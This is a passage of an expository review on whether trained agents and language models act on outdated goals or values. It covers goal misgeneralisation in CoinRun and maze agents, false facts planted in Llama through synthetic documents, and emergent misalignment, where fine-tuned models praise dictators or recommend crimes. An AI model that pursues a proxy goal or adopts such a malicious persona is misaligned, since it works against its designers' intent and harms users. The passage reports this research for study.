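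Bush and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal activity to predict, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. The classifiers were far more accurate using this activity than using the board alone, so the agent was representing its own future moves. When drawn on the board, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew from both ends, and the agent sometimes dropped one that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps before moving, the predictions became more accurate, as expected if it was still planning.

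To test whether these predictions affected the agent's choices, Bush and colleagues designed levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to represent a plan to take the long one. The agent then solved the level by taking the long route in 90 to 99 per cent of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Similar changes to the planned route of a box worked in 56 to 81 per cent of cases, while random changes of the same size worked in no more than 34 per cent on average. The researchers also give examples of the agent changing its plan when walls appeared or disappeared.

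So an agent trained only by reward can use a new fact at once. "Model-free" describes the algorithm that trained this agent, but the agent itself learned to represent where its actions would lead. However, the evidence comes mainly from one game, and Bush and colleagues say it is still unknown whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The evidence is also about how the agent finds routes. An agent could find its way around a new wall perfectly and still push boxes onto a target that no longer earned a reward. Outcome devaluation tests for this kind of failure.

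### What planning costs

Even an agent that can plan has reason to store values. If it has b options at each step and wants to consider every possible sequence of d steps, it has to evaluate

b + b² + … + bᵈ = b(bᵈ − 1)/(b − 1)

situations. A Sokoban player can move in four directions, so looking ten steps ahead takes about 1.4 million evaluations, and looking twenty steps ahead takes about 1.5 trillion. If each action could turn out in two ways, ten steps would take 1.2 billion. An agent with a table looks up four stored values, however far away the consequences are.

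An agent that knows where it wants to end up can plan with fewer evaluations by searching forward from the start and backward from the end, as the Sokoban agent seems to do. Searching five steps from each end takes about 2,700 evaluations for a ten-step route. The number still grows exponentially with distance, and many tasks don't have a known end point to work back from.

Moskovitz and colleagues argue that habits help an agent with new tasks, because a simple default policy keeps what many tasks have in common. Their agent, trained with a penalty on complexity, needed fewer trials to find the shortest path to new goals than the same agent without the penalty. If they are right, an agent with more computing power would still have reason to form habits, although it could override them more easily.

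### Refreshing old values

An agent can also keep its stored values and update them between decisions. Botvinick and colleagues describe experience replay, one of the methods that let a program called the Deep Q-Network learn Atari games reliably. The agent records each step it takes and later learns from those records again in random order.

In the worked example, one record would be that action A in situation s1 earned no reward and led to s2. The best entry at s2 has now fallen to 0, so replaying this record lowers the entry for A just as a wasted trip would. After six replays, the agent takes C the next time it is at s1, without having made any wasted trips.

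Replaying old records can also bring back old mistakes. The agent still has records from when B earned 10, and replaying one raises the entry for B from 0 to 1. Dyna, a method that Richard Sutton introduced around 1990, avoids this by having the agent practise on experience simulated with its current model of the world, as long as that model is up to date.

Replay takes computation too. If the agent has a million records and picks among them at random, it will need about six million replays to replay the one for A six times. It could instead work backwards from the entry that changed, but then it has to know which actions lead there. If the bad news is ten steps away from the choice, the correction has to pass through all the entries in between.

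Replay thus lets new information reach stored values after a delay, instead of not at all. Majeed's distinction between being closed to knowledge at the moment and being closed to it for good applies here. An agent that has to choose right after hearing the news may act on the old value, but it may not if it first has an hour to replay its experience. Updating the agent's behavior needn't involve changes to stored connections. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) describes an extension of the 2018 network that uses imagined experience to update its policy through its internal activity alone.

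### Habits without values

Replay corrects a habit only if the habit is an estimate of reward. Kevin Miller and colleagues proposed in 2019 that habits form by repetition and aren't estimates of reward. On their view, which Moskovitz and colleagues compare with their own, doing something in a given situation makes a person or animal more likely to do it there again, whether or not it brought a reward.

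If the commuter's habit of turning onto a road she knows is closed is a stored value, each wasted trip lowers it. But the habit could instead be a strength between 0 and 1 that moves a tenth of the way towards 1 whenever she takes that road and a tenth of the way towards 0 whenever she takes another. A wasted trip would then raise it from 0.9 to 0.91 despite her disappointment, and she could weaken the habit only by driving another way.

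This undermines Haas's prediction that weakness of will caused by habit will correct itself, since each lapse would make the next more likely. It also means that a stale habit can't be false in the way a stored value can, because a habit strength of 0.9 doesn't estimate anything. The agent may still want to be rid of the habit, even though no fact contradicts it.

Some of the evidence fits this view. Rats choosing between two ports for juice tend to repeat their earlier choices whether or not those choices were rewarded. In simulations of that experiment, agents with a default policy did the same, while agents that only maximised reward didn't. Moskovitz and colleagues also cite a study in which dopamine in one part of the striatum seemed to signal how far an action, rather than a reward, differed from what was expected. But the results of de Wit and colleagues are as hard to reconcile with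 this view as with stored values. Repetition also doesn't readily explain a fear, which can begin with a single bite and needn't involve any repeated action.

### Too strong and too narrow

Not every learner trained by reward stores values that go out of date. The Sokoban agent learned from reward by a model-free method, and it changes its plans when a wall moves. Whether a trained agent ignores a fact seems to depend on how often using that fact helped during training. Sokoban levels differ from one another, so an agent that ignored the walls would rarely solve one. In the 2016 version of the two-step task, the better stage was set by chance in every episode. But the default policy in the navigation task could predict the right corner nine times out of ten without the cue, and it learned to ignore the cue. These agents differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

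The claim is also too narrow, because reward isn't the only kind of training that can have this effect. The default policy learned by imitating the control policy, not directly from reward, and a habit that grows by repetition doesn't need reward either. An agent trained entirely on examples of good behaviour could still ignore a fact if that fact had hardly ever mattered in the examples.

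## What reward-trained agents do when the goal changes

Outcome devaluation would be a fair test of whether a trained agent ignores a fact that counts against its goal. In this test, well-trained rats kept pressing a lever for food they no longer wanted. In November 2026, Schulz and Scheuber described a way to run the test on an artificial agent.

### A devaluation test for machines

Schulz and Scheuber are interested in psychiatry. Gillan and colleagues had found that patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder, more often than healthy people, kept responding for some outcomes after the experimenters told them that these were now worthless. As with the patients who kept avoiding a disconnected shock, the cause might be weak planning or strong habits. Schulz and Scheuber want to know which would be enough to produce the same behaviour in a machine.

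In their design, the agent first learns to earn rewards by responding to cues. One copy trains briefly and an identical copy trains for much longer, so any difference between them comes from the extra training. The experimenter then devalues one outcome, either by telling the agent that the outcome is now worthless or by setting its reward to zero in a separate phase without saying so. As with the rats, the agent gets no feedback during the final test, so it can't learn from its own responses.

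The experimenter also tests whether the agent knows which response earns which outcome. This is the most important part of the design for the question of recalcitrance, because an agent that doesn't know this can't tell that bad news about an outcome applies to its response, and would carry on out of ignorance. Gillan's patients knew less about these links than the healthy participants did, so ignorance may explain some of their persistence.

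If the agent is bad at planning, it should keep responding whether its training was brief or long, and it should do badly on the test of what it knows. If its habits are too strong, it should keep responding only after long training while still knowing what each response earns, which would make its motive recalcitrant.

The experimenter can also silence the pathway in the agent's network that leads straight from the cue to the response. This should stop the agent from responding for the worthless outcome if habit is responsible, but not if poor planning is. Schulz and Scheuber consider this the most informative part of the experiment, because an agent can solve a simple task in many ways and its behaviour reveals little about which one it is using. But researchers must first be able to tell the agent's planning and habit components apart, which is rarely possible in current networks. The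 rival explanation is mostly about agents that have no separate habit pathway to silence.

A language model might also keep responding because it was trained on a great deal of text about habits, and text about long practice leads it to continue that way. To check for this, Schulz and Scheuber propose a told copy, which is the same model given a description of the training history instead of the reward training. If the told copy stops responding for the worthless outcome while the trained model continues, the rewards had an effect that the description didn't. If both continue, the experiment can't separate the effect of the rewards from the effect of a description.

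That inference needs some evidence that the copy can use such a description, since a small model might fail to follow it. The experimenter therefore has to test the copy on a separate task first. Even then, Schulz and Scheuber consider the result fairly weak evidence, because reading about a history may affect a model differently from training on it.

Schulz and Scheuber say that nobody has run this proposed experiment, and no one appears to have published a run since. The nearest experiment with copies of a language model is Schulz's *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity* (2026). It compares pairs of identical copies that receive the same rewards, but only one copy's rewards depend on what it does. According to Schulz and Scheuber, the copy with control over its rewards later learned a new task faster in all sixteen pairs. So training by reward can have lasting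 effects that depend on more than the number of rewards. But the experiment didn't make a reward worthless afterwards or include a told copy.

Han, Doya and colleagues (2024), in *Synergizing habits and goals with variational Bayes*, came closer to a devaluation test by simulating devaluation with a robot trained for between 40,000 and 320,000 steps. They found more habitual behaviour after longer training. The robot forms a habitual intention from what it sees, and a goal-directed intention that also uses an image of its goal. It then averages the two, giving more weight to the less uncertain one. If the habitual intention has a variance of 0.01 and the goal-directed one 0.04, their weights are 1/0.01 = 100 and 1/0.04 = 25, so the habitual intention gets 80 per cent of the total weight. Because Han and colleagues built in a habitual part that never receives the goal, the simulation can't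 show whether an undivided agent would do the same.

Moskovitz and colleagues' lever-pressing agent doesn't settle this either. It had 750 trials to learn that pressing the lever no longer brought a reward, and the researchers measured its pressing at the end of them. This tests how slowly an agent relearns, whereas a devaluation test has to measure its behavior before it relearns anything.

### Maze agents that keep their old goals

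In a much larger experiment, Brown and Young (2026) tested which goals agents still pursue after their training has moved on to a different one. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* describes how they trained 298 agents to reach objects in small mazes, each with a colour and a shape, such as a red cross. Agents received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal object, which ended the episode, and −0.1 for every other step. Some agents trained on one goal for 3 million steps, while others trained on a second goal for 3 million more. Some training mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

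Brown and Young then put every agent in mazes containing two objects. Four colours and six shapes give 24 possible objects and 276 pairs, and each agent faced each pair in 100 episodes. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first, or whether it reached neither within 200 steps. Many of the objects had a colour or shape that had never belonged to a goal.

An agent in such a maze might have wandered at random, since nothing in its training required it to prefer one of two unfamiliar objects. To test whether the agents' choices were consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the system that rates chess players. The chance that the agent picks A over B is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), where d is A's score minus B's, so a lead of 100 points means a 64 per cent chance. They calculated the scores from three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which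 object the agent would choose more often in each of the rest. Leaving out near ties, the predictions were right for 89.73 per cent of those pairs. This figure measures how consistent an agent's choices are with each other, not how well anyone could have predicted them from its training.

The agents also kept values from the first stage. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still had a much stronger preference for blue objects and diamond-shaped objects than an agent trained only on red crosses. Brown and Young found the same pattern across the two-stage agents trained without distractors. Agents whose first goal had a certain colour or shape valued that feature much more than agents with otherwise identical training without it, even though it played no part in their second goal.

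To explain this, Brown and Young built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training alone. Each agent's network has 4.8 million parameters, but the model describes the agent with ten underlying numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. An object's value is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape. In simulated training, the model raises the values of the goal's features towards a target for the goal as a whole. In the full model, some features gain value faster than others, and training on one can affect another. The cross shape has an especially strong effect, while black, which is also the colour of the maze walls, has a weak one.

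A simplified version shows why old values persist. Suppose all features count equally and start at 0, and the target is 1.4. Training on blue diamonds raises blue and diamond to 0.7 each. Training on red crosses then raises red and cross to 0.7 each. Nothing blue or diamond-shaped appears in the second stage, so the values for blue and diamond don't change, and a blue diamond is still worth 1.4.

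If the first goal was a red diamond, a red cross is already worth 0.7 when the second stage begins, so training has to add only another 0.7. It divides this equally between the two features, so red ends up at 1.05 and cross at 0.35. Brown and Young's agents behaved similarly. Agents that had gone from red diamonds to red crosses valued red more than before, but valued crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses did. Psychologists call a similar effect in animals "blocking". An animal that already expects food after a light learns little about a bell later added to the light.

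The full model correctly predicted which of two objects an agent would reach more often in 87.71 per cent of pairs, or 79.03 per cent when Brown and Young excluded episodes in which the agent reached neither. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 77.28 and 71.69 per cent, so earlier training clearly helps predict which object an agent will go for. The order of the stages mattered much less, since a version that ignored it scored 87.10 per cent on the first measure. These scores are for the agents that Brown and Young used to fit the model, but its error was only slightly larger for agents they left out.

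Brown and Young's results generalise only to a limited extent because they used one kind of network, one training algorithm and one kind of maze, with at most two stages. They also trained each agent only once, though the large number of related agents partly makes up for that.

### The coin at the end of the level

An agent can also learn a goal that only happened to coincide with the one its designers intended. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when the agent competently pursues that goal in new situations. The best-known case, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses as its example, comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) by Lauro Langosco and colleagues. They trained agents on CoinRun, a simple platform game in which the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. During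 training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end of the level.

Such agents can run into the coin by accident on their way to the right, so it is easy to overestimate how often they succeed. In *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent collected 59.13 per cent of the coins, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The difference may have come from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

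More varied training prevents the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that when the coin could appear anywhere in the last fifth of the level during training, the agent learned to find it anywhere in the level. In Langosco's experiments, moving the coin in 2 per cent of the training levels was enough. But a designer who doesn't know what the agent has mistaken for the goal may not know which levels to add.

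*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proposes letting an adversary find those levels. Its main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. The cheese is usually in the top left corner, so the mouse may learn to go to the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose finding the cheese is worth 1, and the cheese is elsewhere in one maze out of a hundred. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average, so training that stops once the mouse is within 0.01 of the best possible average could stop with this mouse.

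Regret measures how much worse an agent does in a particular level than the best possible agent would:

G(π, θ) = max V(π′, θ) − V(π, θ)

Here V(π, θ) is the expected return, or total reward, of policy π in level θ, and the maximum is over all policies π′. In a maze where the cheese has moved, the corner-running mouse gets 0 and could have got 1, so its regret is 1. In minimax regret training, an adversary chooses the levels where regret is highest, and the agent learns to minimize that regret. The adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese away from the corner until the mouse learned to look for the cheese. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy whose worst-case regret is within a small amount ε of the lowest achievable will also come within ε of the best possible return on any new mix of the same levels.

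Real training methods only approximate this. The researchers tried them in the corner cheese maze, in a maze where the cheese usually lies on a dish, and in a maze where the agent collects keys to open chests. Standard training needed levels that distinguished the true goal from the false one to make up about 10 per cent of the total in the corner and key mazes, and about 1 per cent in the dish maze. The regret-based methods all succeeded with 1 per cent in the corner maze. The strongest method, which could edit levels and calculated regret exactly, performed well in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

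The same level-editing method did worse in the key maze than standard training when it had to estimate regret from the agent's past results. High scores in the revealing levels were hard to get by chance, so the adversary underestimated how much better the agent could have done. The approach also needs a correct reward in the rare levels and a way for the adversary to find or create those levels.

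These agents learned to respond to the position of the cheese because it often affected their reward, just as the Sokoban agent learned to respond to its walls. No module had to be removed. But this training gives the agent a better goal from the start, so it doesn't test whether an agent that already has a goal will give it up on learning that the goal is worthless.

### Did the agents know better?

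Nobody has shown that any of these agents knew a fact that counted against its goal. While Brown and Young's agent was learning to reach red crosses, it never found out that blue diamonds no longer earned a reward. It may have kept pursuing them out of ignorance rather than recalcitrance, like the man who hasn't yet learned that the bottle contains petrol. Or it may want both diamonds and crosses, which wouldn't be recalcitrance either.

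The same goes for CoinRun. The agent had no evidence that the coin mattered more than the end of the level, because in training the coin was always there. If the agent now wants to reach the end of the level for its own sake, its designers' intention that it collect coins doesn't count against that goal, just as the coin toss didn't count against the other agent's wish for kestrels.

Brown and Young could have come closer to a devaluation test by using the old goal as a distractor in the second stage. The agent could then have learned that blue diamonds no longer gave any reward. But their analysis of persistent values covers only agents that trained without distractors.

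Langosco and colleagues do report something that looks like a conflict within an agent. Their agent had an actor, which chose the actions, and a critic, which estimated future reward and helped to train the actor. When the researchers made the wall at the end of the level passable, the actor kept going right and walked through it, although the critic gave the highest value to standing against the wall. The two disagreed, but the critic had not learned the real goal either, since the presence of the coin made no discernible difference to its estimates.

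A defender of the rival explanation can fairly answer the charge of ignorance by pointing out that an agent like Brown and Young's can learn only through more experience that something is no longer rewarded. Their results suggest that experience with one goal leaves unrelated old values largely unchanged. These values survived in a single network that nobody had divided into a planner and a habit system. So the experiment shows that values can outlast the training that produced them without built-in modules, as the rival explanation requires.

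But it needs more than that. The agent with the table kept choosing A even though it had already learned that B earned nothing and could use that fact. Brown and Young's agents had no comparable fact to use. If they had learned that blue diamonds were worthless, they might or might not have stopped pursuing them at once.

Agents' behavior in the mazes with keys and chests comes closer to recalcitrance than anything else in these studies. Most training levels had three keys and ten chests, so picking up every key was sensible. Other levels had ten keys and three chests. An agent that had seen too few of those levels put too much effort into collecting keys, including keys it could never use. It knew how many chests there were, at least in the sense that the layout of the maze was part of its input, and it could open chests with the keys it had. But the number of chests evidently had too little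 effect on how much it wanted another key.

Even so, the agent may never have worked out that a fourth key is useless when there are three chests. To test whether ignorance explains the key gathering, an experimenter could first let the agent learn, in rooms without loose keys, that chests no longer contain a reward. If it then stopped opening chests but kept gathering keys back in the maze, ignorance about the chests would be a poor explanation. It might still have come to want keys for their own sake, as the former believer came to want to help the poor, but the experimenter can't ask a maze agent what it wants the keys for.

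## Whether language models connect what they know

A language model can answer questions about what it has learned, so it is easier to check whether it has the relevant facts than it is with a maze agent. Language models also look more like unified reasoners than maze agents do. A single network contains everything a model has learned about chemistry, law and dogs, and the model learned most of it from one task, predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text.

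But one network and one training objective don't guarantee that a model can use everything it has learned wherever it is relevant. The agent that kept choosing action A had only one table, and the default policy in Moskovitz and colleagues' model learned to ignore a cue that it always received. Training strengthens the connections that improve a network's predictions, so it is unlikely to connect two facts if combining them never improved those predictions.

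A unified reasoner has to use what it learns to update both its other beliefs and its motives. Someone who learns that Fido has lost his teeth should conclude that Fido can't chew through his lead, and should also stop wanting to avoid him. A language model's beliefs could be well connected even if its motives, like a recalcitrant fear, didn't respond to them.

### Facts stored in one direction

In *The Reversal Curse* (2023), Berglund, Tong and colleagues tested a very simple step from one fact to another. They fine-tuned models, or trained already trained models further, on facts about fictional people. One set of facts put the description first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". Another set put the name first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each set contained 30 facts, each worded in 30 ways.

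The researchers then gave the models descriptions and asked for the names. The largest version of GPT-3 got 96.7 per cent right when the description had come first in training, and none when the name had come first. When the name had come first, the models gave the correct name no higher probability than a random name. Yet the training data also included other facts in both orders, from which a model could have learned that such sentences are reversible.

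GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79 per cent of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33 per cent of the time. This evidence is weaker because nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly what GPT-4 was trained on, and its training may have discouraged it from giving personal information. But models without that training were also much better at naming the parent than the celebrity.

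The models could easily reverse the sentence when it was in the prompt, so they had the necessary logic. They failed only when the fact was stored in the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts.

The failure comes largely from predicting text from left to right. As *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) explains, a sentence in which A comes before B trains the model to predict B from A, but not A from B. In principle, the model could still work out the answer using Bayes' rule:

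p(A|B) = p(B|A) p(A) / p(B)

The model could search the names it knows for the one most likely to lead to that description, but nothing in its training makes it do this. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves for a simplified model that, after training on one direction alone, the right answer to the reversed question scores no higher than the wrong ones.

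Better training can fix the behaviour. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases intact, and greatly improved their answers to reversed questions. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, hid parts of sentences and trained models to fill them in. One model then correctly answered 86.4 per cent of reversed questions about fictional celebrities, while ordinary next-token training left accuracy near zero. But accuracy fell to zero again when the researchers never hid the first name in a sentence, so that the model never had to predict it.

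Coda-Forno and colleagues also looked inside the successful models, where a fact and its reverse seemed to be stored as separate entries. In one model, a simple classifier couldn't distinguish the relation between a fact and its reverse from the relation between two unrelated facts. The models were small, and the classifier could have missed a more complicated link. But the result suggests that a model can answer consistently in both directions without connecting the fact to its reverse, much as the agent with the table could learn the right value for A only by taking A again.

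Linking two facts can be hard too. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) describes models, including GPT-4o, that learned made-up facts and then had to combine them without writing out any steps. Suppose a model learns from separate documents that Ann is married to Bob and that Bob was born in Lima. To say where Ann's husband was born, it has to combine the two. The models failed when both facts were made up, but could succeed when one was a real fact they already knew. Newer models do much better with real facts, and GPT-6 Astra can sometimes link four or five without writing anything down. But those facts probably appear in many contexts in its training data, so this doesn't show that it can link facts it has only just learned.

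### Implanting a false fact

Changing something a model already believes is a harder test, because the change should affect many other beliefs. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that cakes are normally baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

They compared three methods of introducing a false fact to a model. The first was to state the fact in the model's instructions. The second was to edit the model's weights directly to link a subject to a new answer. The third was to train the model on 40,000 documents consistent with the fact, such as news articles and textbooks, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. Another model had written the 40,000 documents.

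To see whether the false temperature had spread, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment. Facts added by direct edits spread poorly. Giving the model the fact in its instructions and training it on documents both affected all three kinds of answer, except when the fact was absurd. A model that had only been told the fact often gave it up when another model argued against it, while a model trained on the documents usually defended it.

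The success of the documents is limited evidence of reasoning, because the model may have learned some of the false fact's consequences from them instead of working them out. Slocum and colleagues generated the documents from a detailed description of a world in which the fact was true, which included some of those consequences. With the same number of less varied documents, the model still answered direct questions well but applied the fact much less to related matters. The false beliefs also typically took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents to appear, whereas a cook needs to hear about a new oven temperature only once.

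Some beliefs remained inconsistent across tasks. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. The readers who accepted a correction about a warehouse fire but kept reasoning from the mistake behaved similarly. More reasoning didn't reliably help. When Slocum and colleagues had another model reason for up to about 1,200 tokens and look for contradictions in its beliefs, its false beliefs barely changed.

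These tests mostly examine whether a change in one factual belief spreads to others. The smart oven test also requires the model to choose a temperature. But the model is still trying to provide a working oven and has only changed its belief about how to do that, like the man who stops drinking from the bottle when he learns that it contains petrol. The experiment also didn't give the model a separate attachment to 350°F that might have survived the change of belief. And training on so many documents could have overwritten any habit of writing "350°F" along with the belief. Slocum and colleagues say they didn't study normative beliefs, which would be closer to motives.

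### Working out facts nobody stated

Models can also reach conclusions that no single training document contains. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers trained models on scattered clues and then asked them what the clues implied. One model correctly identified an unnamed city as Paris and used that to answer further questions, although it had no clues in its prompt and didn't write out its reasoning. Models trained only on the results of single coin flips could determine whether the coin was biased. Others, trained only on pairs of a number x and the value f(x), could define f and calculate its inverse.

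Given the reversal curse, it is surprising that models can invert functions, which requires going from f(x) back to x. They can probably do this because a function follows a rule. A model that has learned to triple numbers can invert the function by dividing by three, but no rule leads from "the composer of 'Abyssal Melodies'" to Uriah Hawthorne. So language models seem to connect facts well when one pattern would help them predict many examples, and badly when each connection is a separate piece of information.

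None of this involves motives. The model that identified Paris had no plan or preference that depended on which city it was.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

In 2025 Betley and colleagues found a much broader kind of spread, which they called emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) mentions answers that praised dictators or recommended crimes. Most of this effect disappeared when the same code appeared as material for a security course.

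*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) found the same thing with bad advice about health, law, money and several other subjects. A model trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money. A reasoning model rewarded during training for wrong answers in a narrow field also became more malicious in general.

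The researchers then looked for features, which are patterns in a network's activity that correspond to recognisable concepts. One feature seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, while weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. Fine-tuning on about 200 harmless examples was enough to remove the misalignment caused by training on insecure code.

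Training on bad code or bad advice may therefore strengthen a kind of character the model has already learned to imitate. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* gives further evidence for this explanation. It identifies a small set of patterns in the network's activity that was present before fine-tuning. Removing these patterns throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding them to a model that hadn't been fine-tuned raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent.

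A language model's conduct in one field is evidently connected to its conduct in others, so it doesn't have a sealed compartment for each subject. But this isn't the kind of connection a unified reasoner needs, since bad advice about brakes gives no reason to rob a bank. Training changed the model's behavior in one field, and this changed its behavior in others, without teaching it any fact relevant to any of them.

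The security course case suggests that the apparent reason for an action affects what a model learns from it. But the researchers changed that reason before training, so they didn't test whether a model that already had a malicious tendency would keep it after being told something that made it pointless. The spread was also uneven. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the same narrow training affects answers to some questions much more than answers to others.

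### A shared workspace

The best evidence that language models have something like a common pool of information comes from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., July 2026). The study takes the idea from a neuroscience theory in which many specialised brain processes work separately, but information that enters a "global workspace" becomes available to all of them.

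A language model processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated

J = E[∂h_final/∂h]

Here h is the network's activity at that layer, and h_final is its activity at the last layer, which the model uses to score possible next words. The derivative measures how a small change in h affects h_final at the same point in the text or later. E is the average over many points in a thousand texts. From J, the researchers could find the pattern in h that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, such as "spider", if the occasion arises.

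Besides preparing the model to say a word, these patterns can affect how it works out an answer. When the researchers asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the pattern for "spider" appeared even though the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 such questions, these replacements produced the intended answer 70 per cent of the time in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54 per cent in the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

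To test whether different processes can use a single piece of information, the researchers made the same replacement, such as China for France, in questions about a country's capital, language and continent. They tested 16 types of question, covering months, animals and numbers as well as countries. The correct new answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the change. So a single representation can serve several purposes, but the success rate is far lower than we would expect if every process always read from the same place. The method may have caused some of the failures, since it can represent only concepts that fit in one token.

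Other processes did not depend on the workspace. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. When they changed the model's representation of a line's length, it reported 65 characters instead of 46 but still ended its lines in the same place.

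This looks a little like a person saying that a dog is harmless while backing away from it, since the model's reports and its behavior come from different processes. But the comparison is loose, because the researchers planted the error in the workspace, and the process that ignored it got the language right. They also don't claim to have found encapsulated modules outside the workspace. The processes that bypass it may not need it for routine work.

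Two of the experiments come closer to testing motives. In one, the prompt described a series of choices between A and B, and the last outcome had made the model either happy or sad. The model then had to decide whether to repeat its last choice. Patterns for "repeat" or "switch" appeared in the workspace, and exchanging them reversed the model's decision. The new information affected a choice, but the prompt supplied both the outcome and the reason to care about it, so the experiment didn't test a motive left by training.

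In the other experiment, the researchers trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. The model then behaved better even when nobody interrupted it, which they hadn't directly trained it to do. Removing the new patterns from the workspace undid most of the improvement. Of all these studies, this one comes closest to measuring whether changing what a model would say also changes what it is inclined to do. But the model learned principles to recite, rather than a fact that made something it already wanted pointless. The experiment also doesn't settle whether models usually act on the principles they state.

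### Are training stages like separate systems?

The modular argument assumes that evolution and early learning shaped people's fears separately from their general reasoning. Language models also learn in stages. Pretraining on a huge amount of text gives them most of their knowledge, fine-tuning on examples teaches them to answer as an assistant, and reward training makes high-scoring answers more likely. So a model might get its facts from one process and its inclinations from another, with nothing to make the two agree.

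Some evidence supports the comparison. The maze agents kept valuing features of their first goal after training on a second. In language models, the form of the training seems to matter as well as the content. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for those most related to the features behind emergent misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on those documents didn't reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on requests and answers made from the same content did. A model can apparently learn more about villains without becoming more inclined to act like one, which is at least consistent with knowledge and conduct being partly separate.

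But every stage adjusts the same network, and later stages seem to build on the results of earlier ones. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes one account of this, in which pretraining teaches a model to imitate many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The patterns behind emergent misalignment fit that account because they existed before the fine-tuning that strengthened them. Zhang and colleagues also used a model's activity before the narrow training to help predict how well-behaved its answers would be afterwards. We would expect that earlier activity to be less useful for prediction if each stage created a separate system.

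Information also crosses between stages of training. Slocum and colleagues took a model that already had its assistant training and taught it false facts using documents like those in pretraining. The model then used those facts when it wrote code for users. Gurnee and colleagues found that assistant training changed the workspace, so that reactions such as empathy or concern about safety appeared there while the model was still reading a user's message.

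The comparison with human subsystems therefore misplaces the separation. On Majeed's view, a fear system is cut off from other knowledge while it operates, not while it develops. A language model's training stages happen at different times, but their effects can interact whenever the model runs. As with the agent that had only a table, an engineer would have no separate module to remove.

Separate training stages could still produce motives that persist against known facts in another way. Suppose a model learns in pretraining that a supplement doesn't work, and later gets rewards for recommending it because users like the recommendation. Reward training could make the model so inclined to recommend the supplement that the fact no longer changes its answer, even if the fact remains available to the rest of the network.

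## Whether language models act on what they judge to be right

A language model has a judgement–action gap when it says one option is right but takes another, as it would if it recommended a supplement it knew to be useless. Researchers have found such gaps in several language models, but they can arise in at least four ways.

The model may have a recalcitrant motivation left over from reward training. Or it may lack skill in using its knowledge, so that it fails to apply what it knows when it writes the recommendation. It may also have a different goal, such as pleasing users. If users like the recommendation, the supplement's uselessness doesn't conflict with that goal. Or it may be role-playing, and write what a salesperson would say because it has learned from text how salespeople talk.

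A unified reasoner could act against what it judges to be right because it has an unwelcome goal or is playing a role. So a gap between a model's judgments and its actions doesn't by itself show that its knowledge fails to influence its choices.

### Buttons and keys

In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) tested the open Gemma 2 models, which have 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, on a simple gambling game. On each of 50 turns, the model presses one of several buttons. Each button gives a random reward with its own average, and the goal is to collect as much reward as possible. The model has to balance pressing the best button so far against trying others that may be better.

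A standard rule for this problem, the upper confidence bound or UCB, gives each button a score that adds a bonus for uncertainty to its average reward. In a common version, the score is

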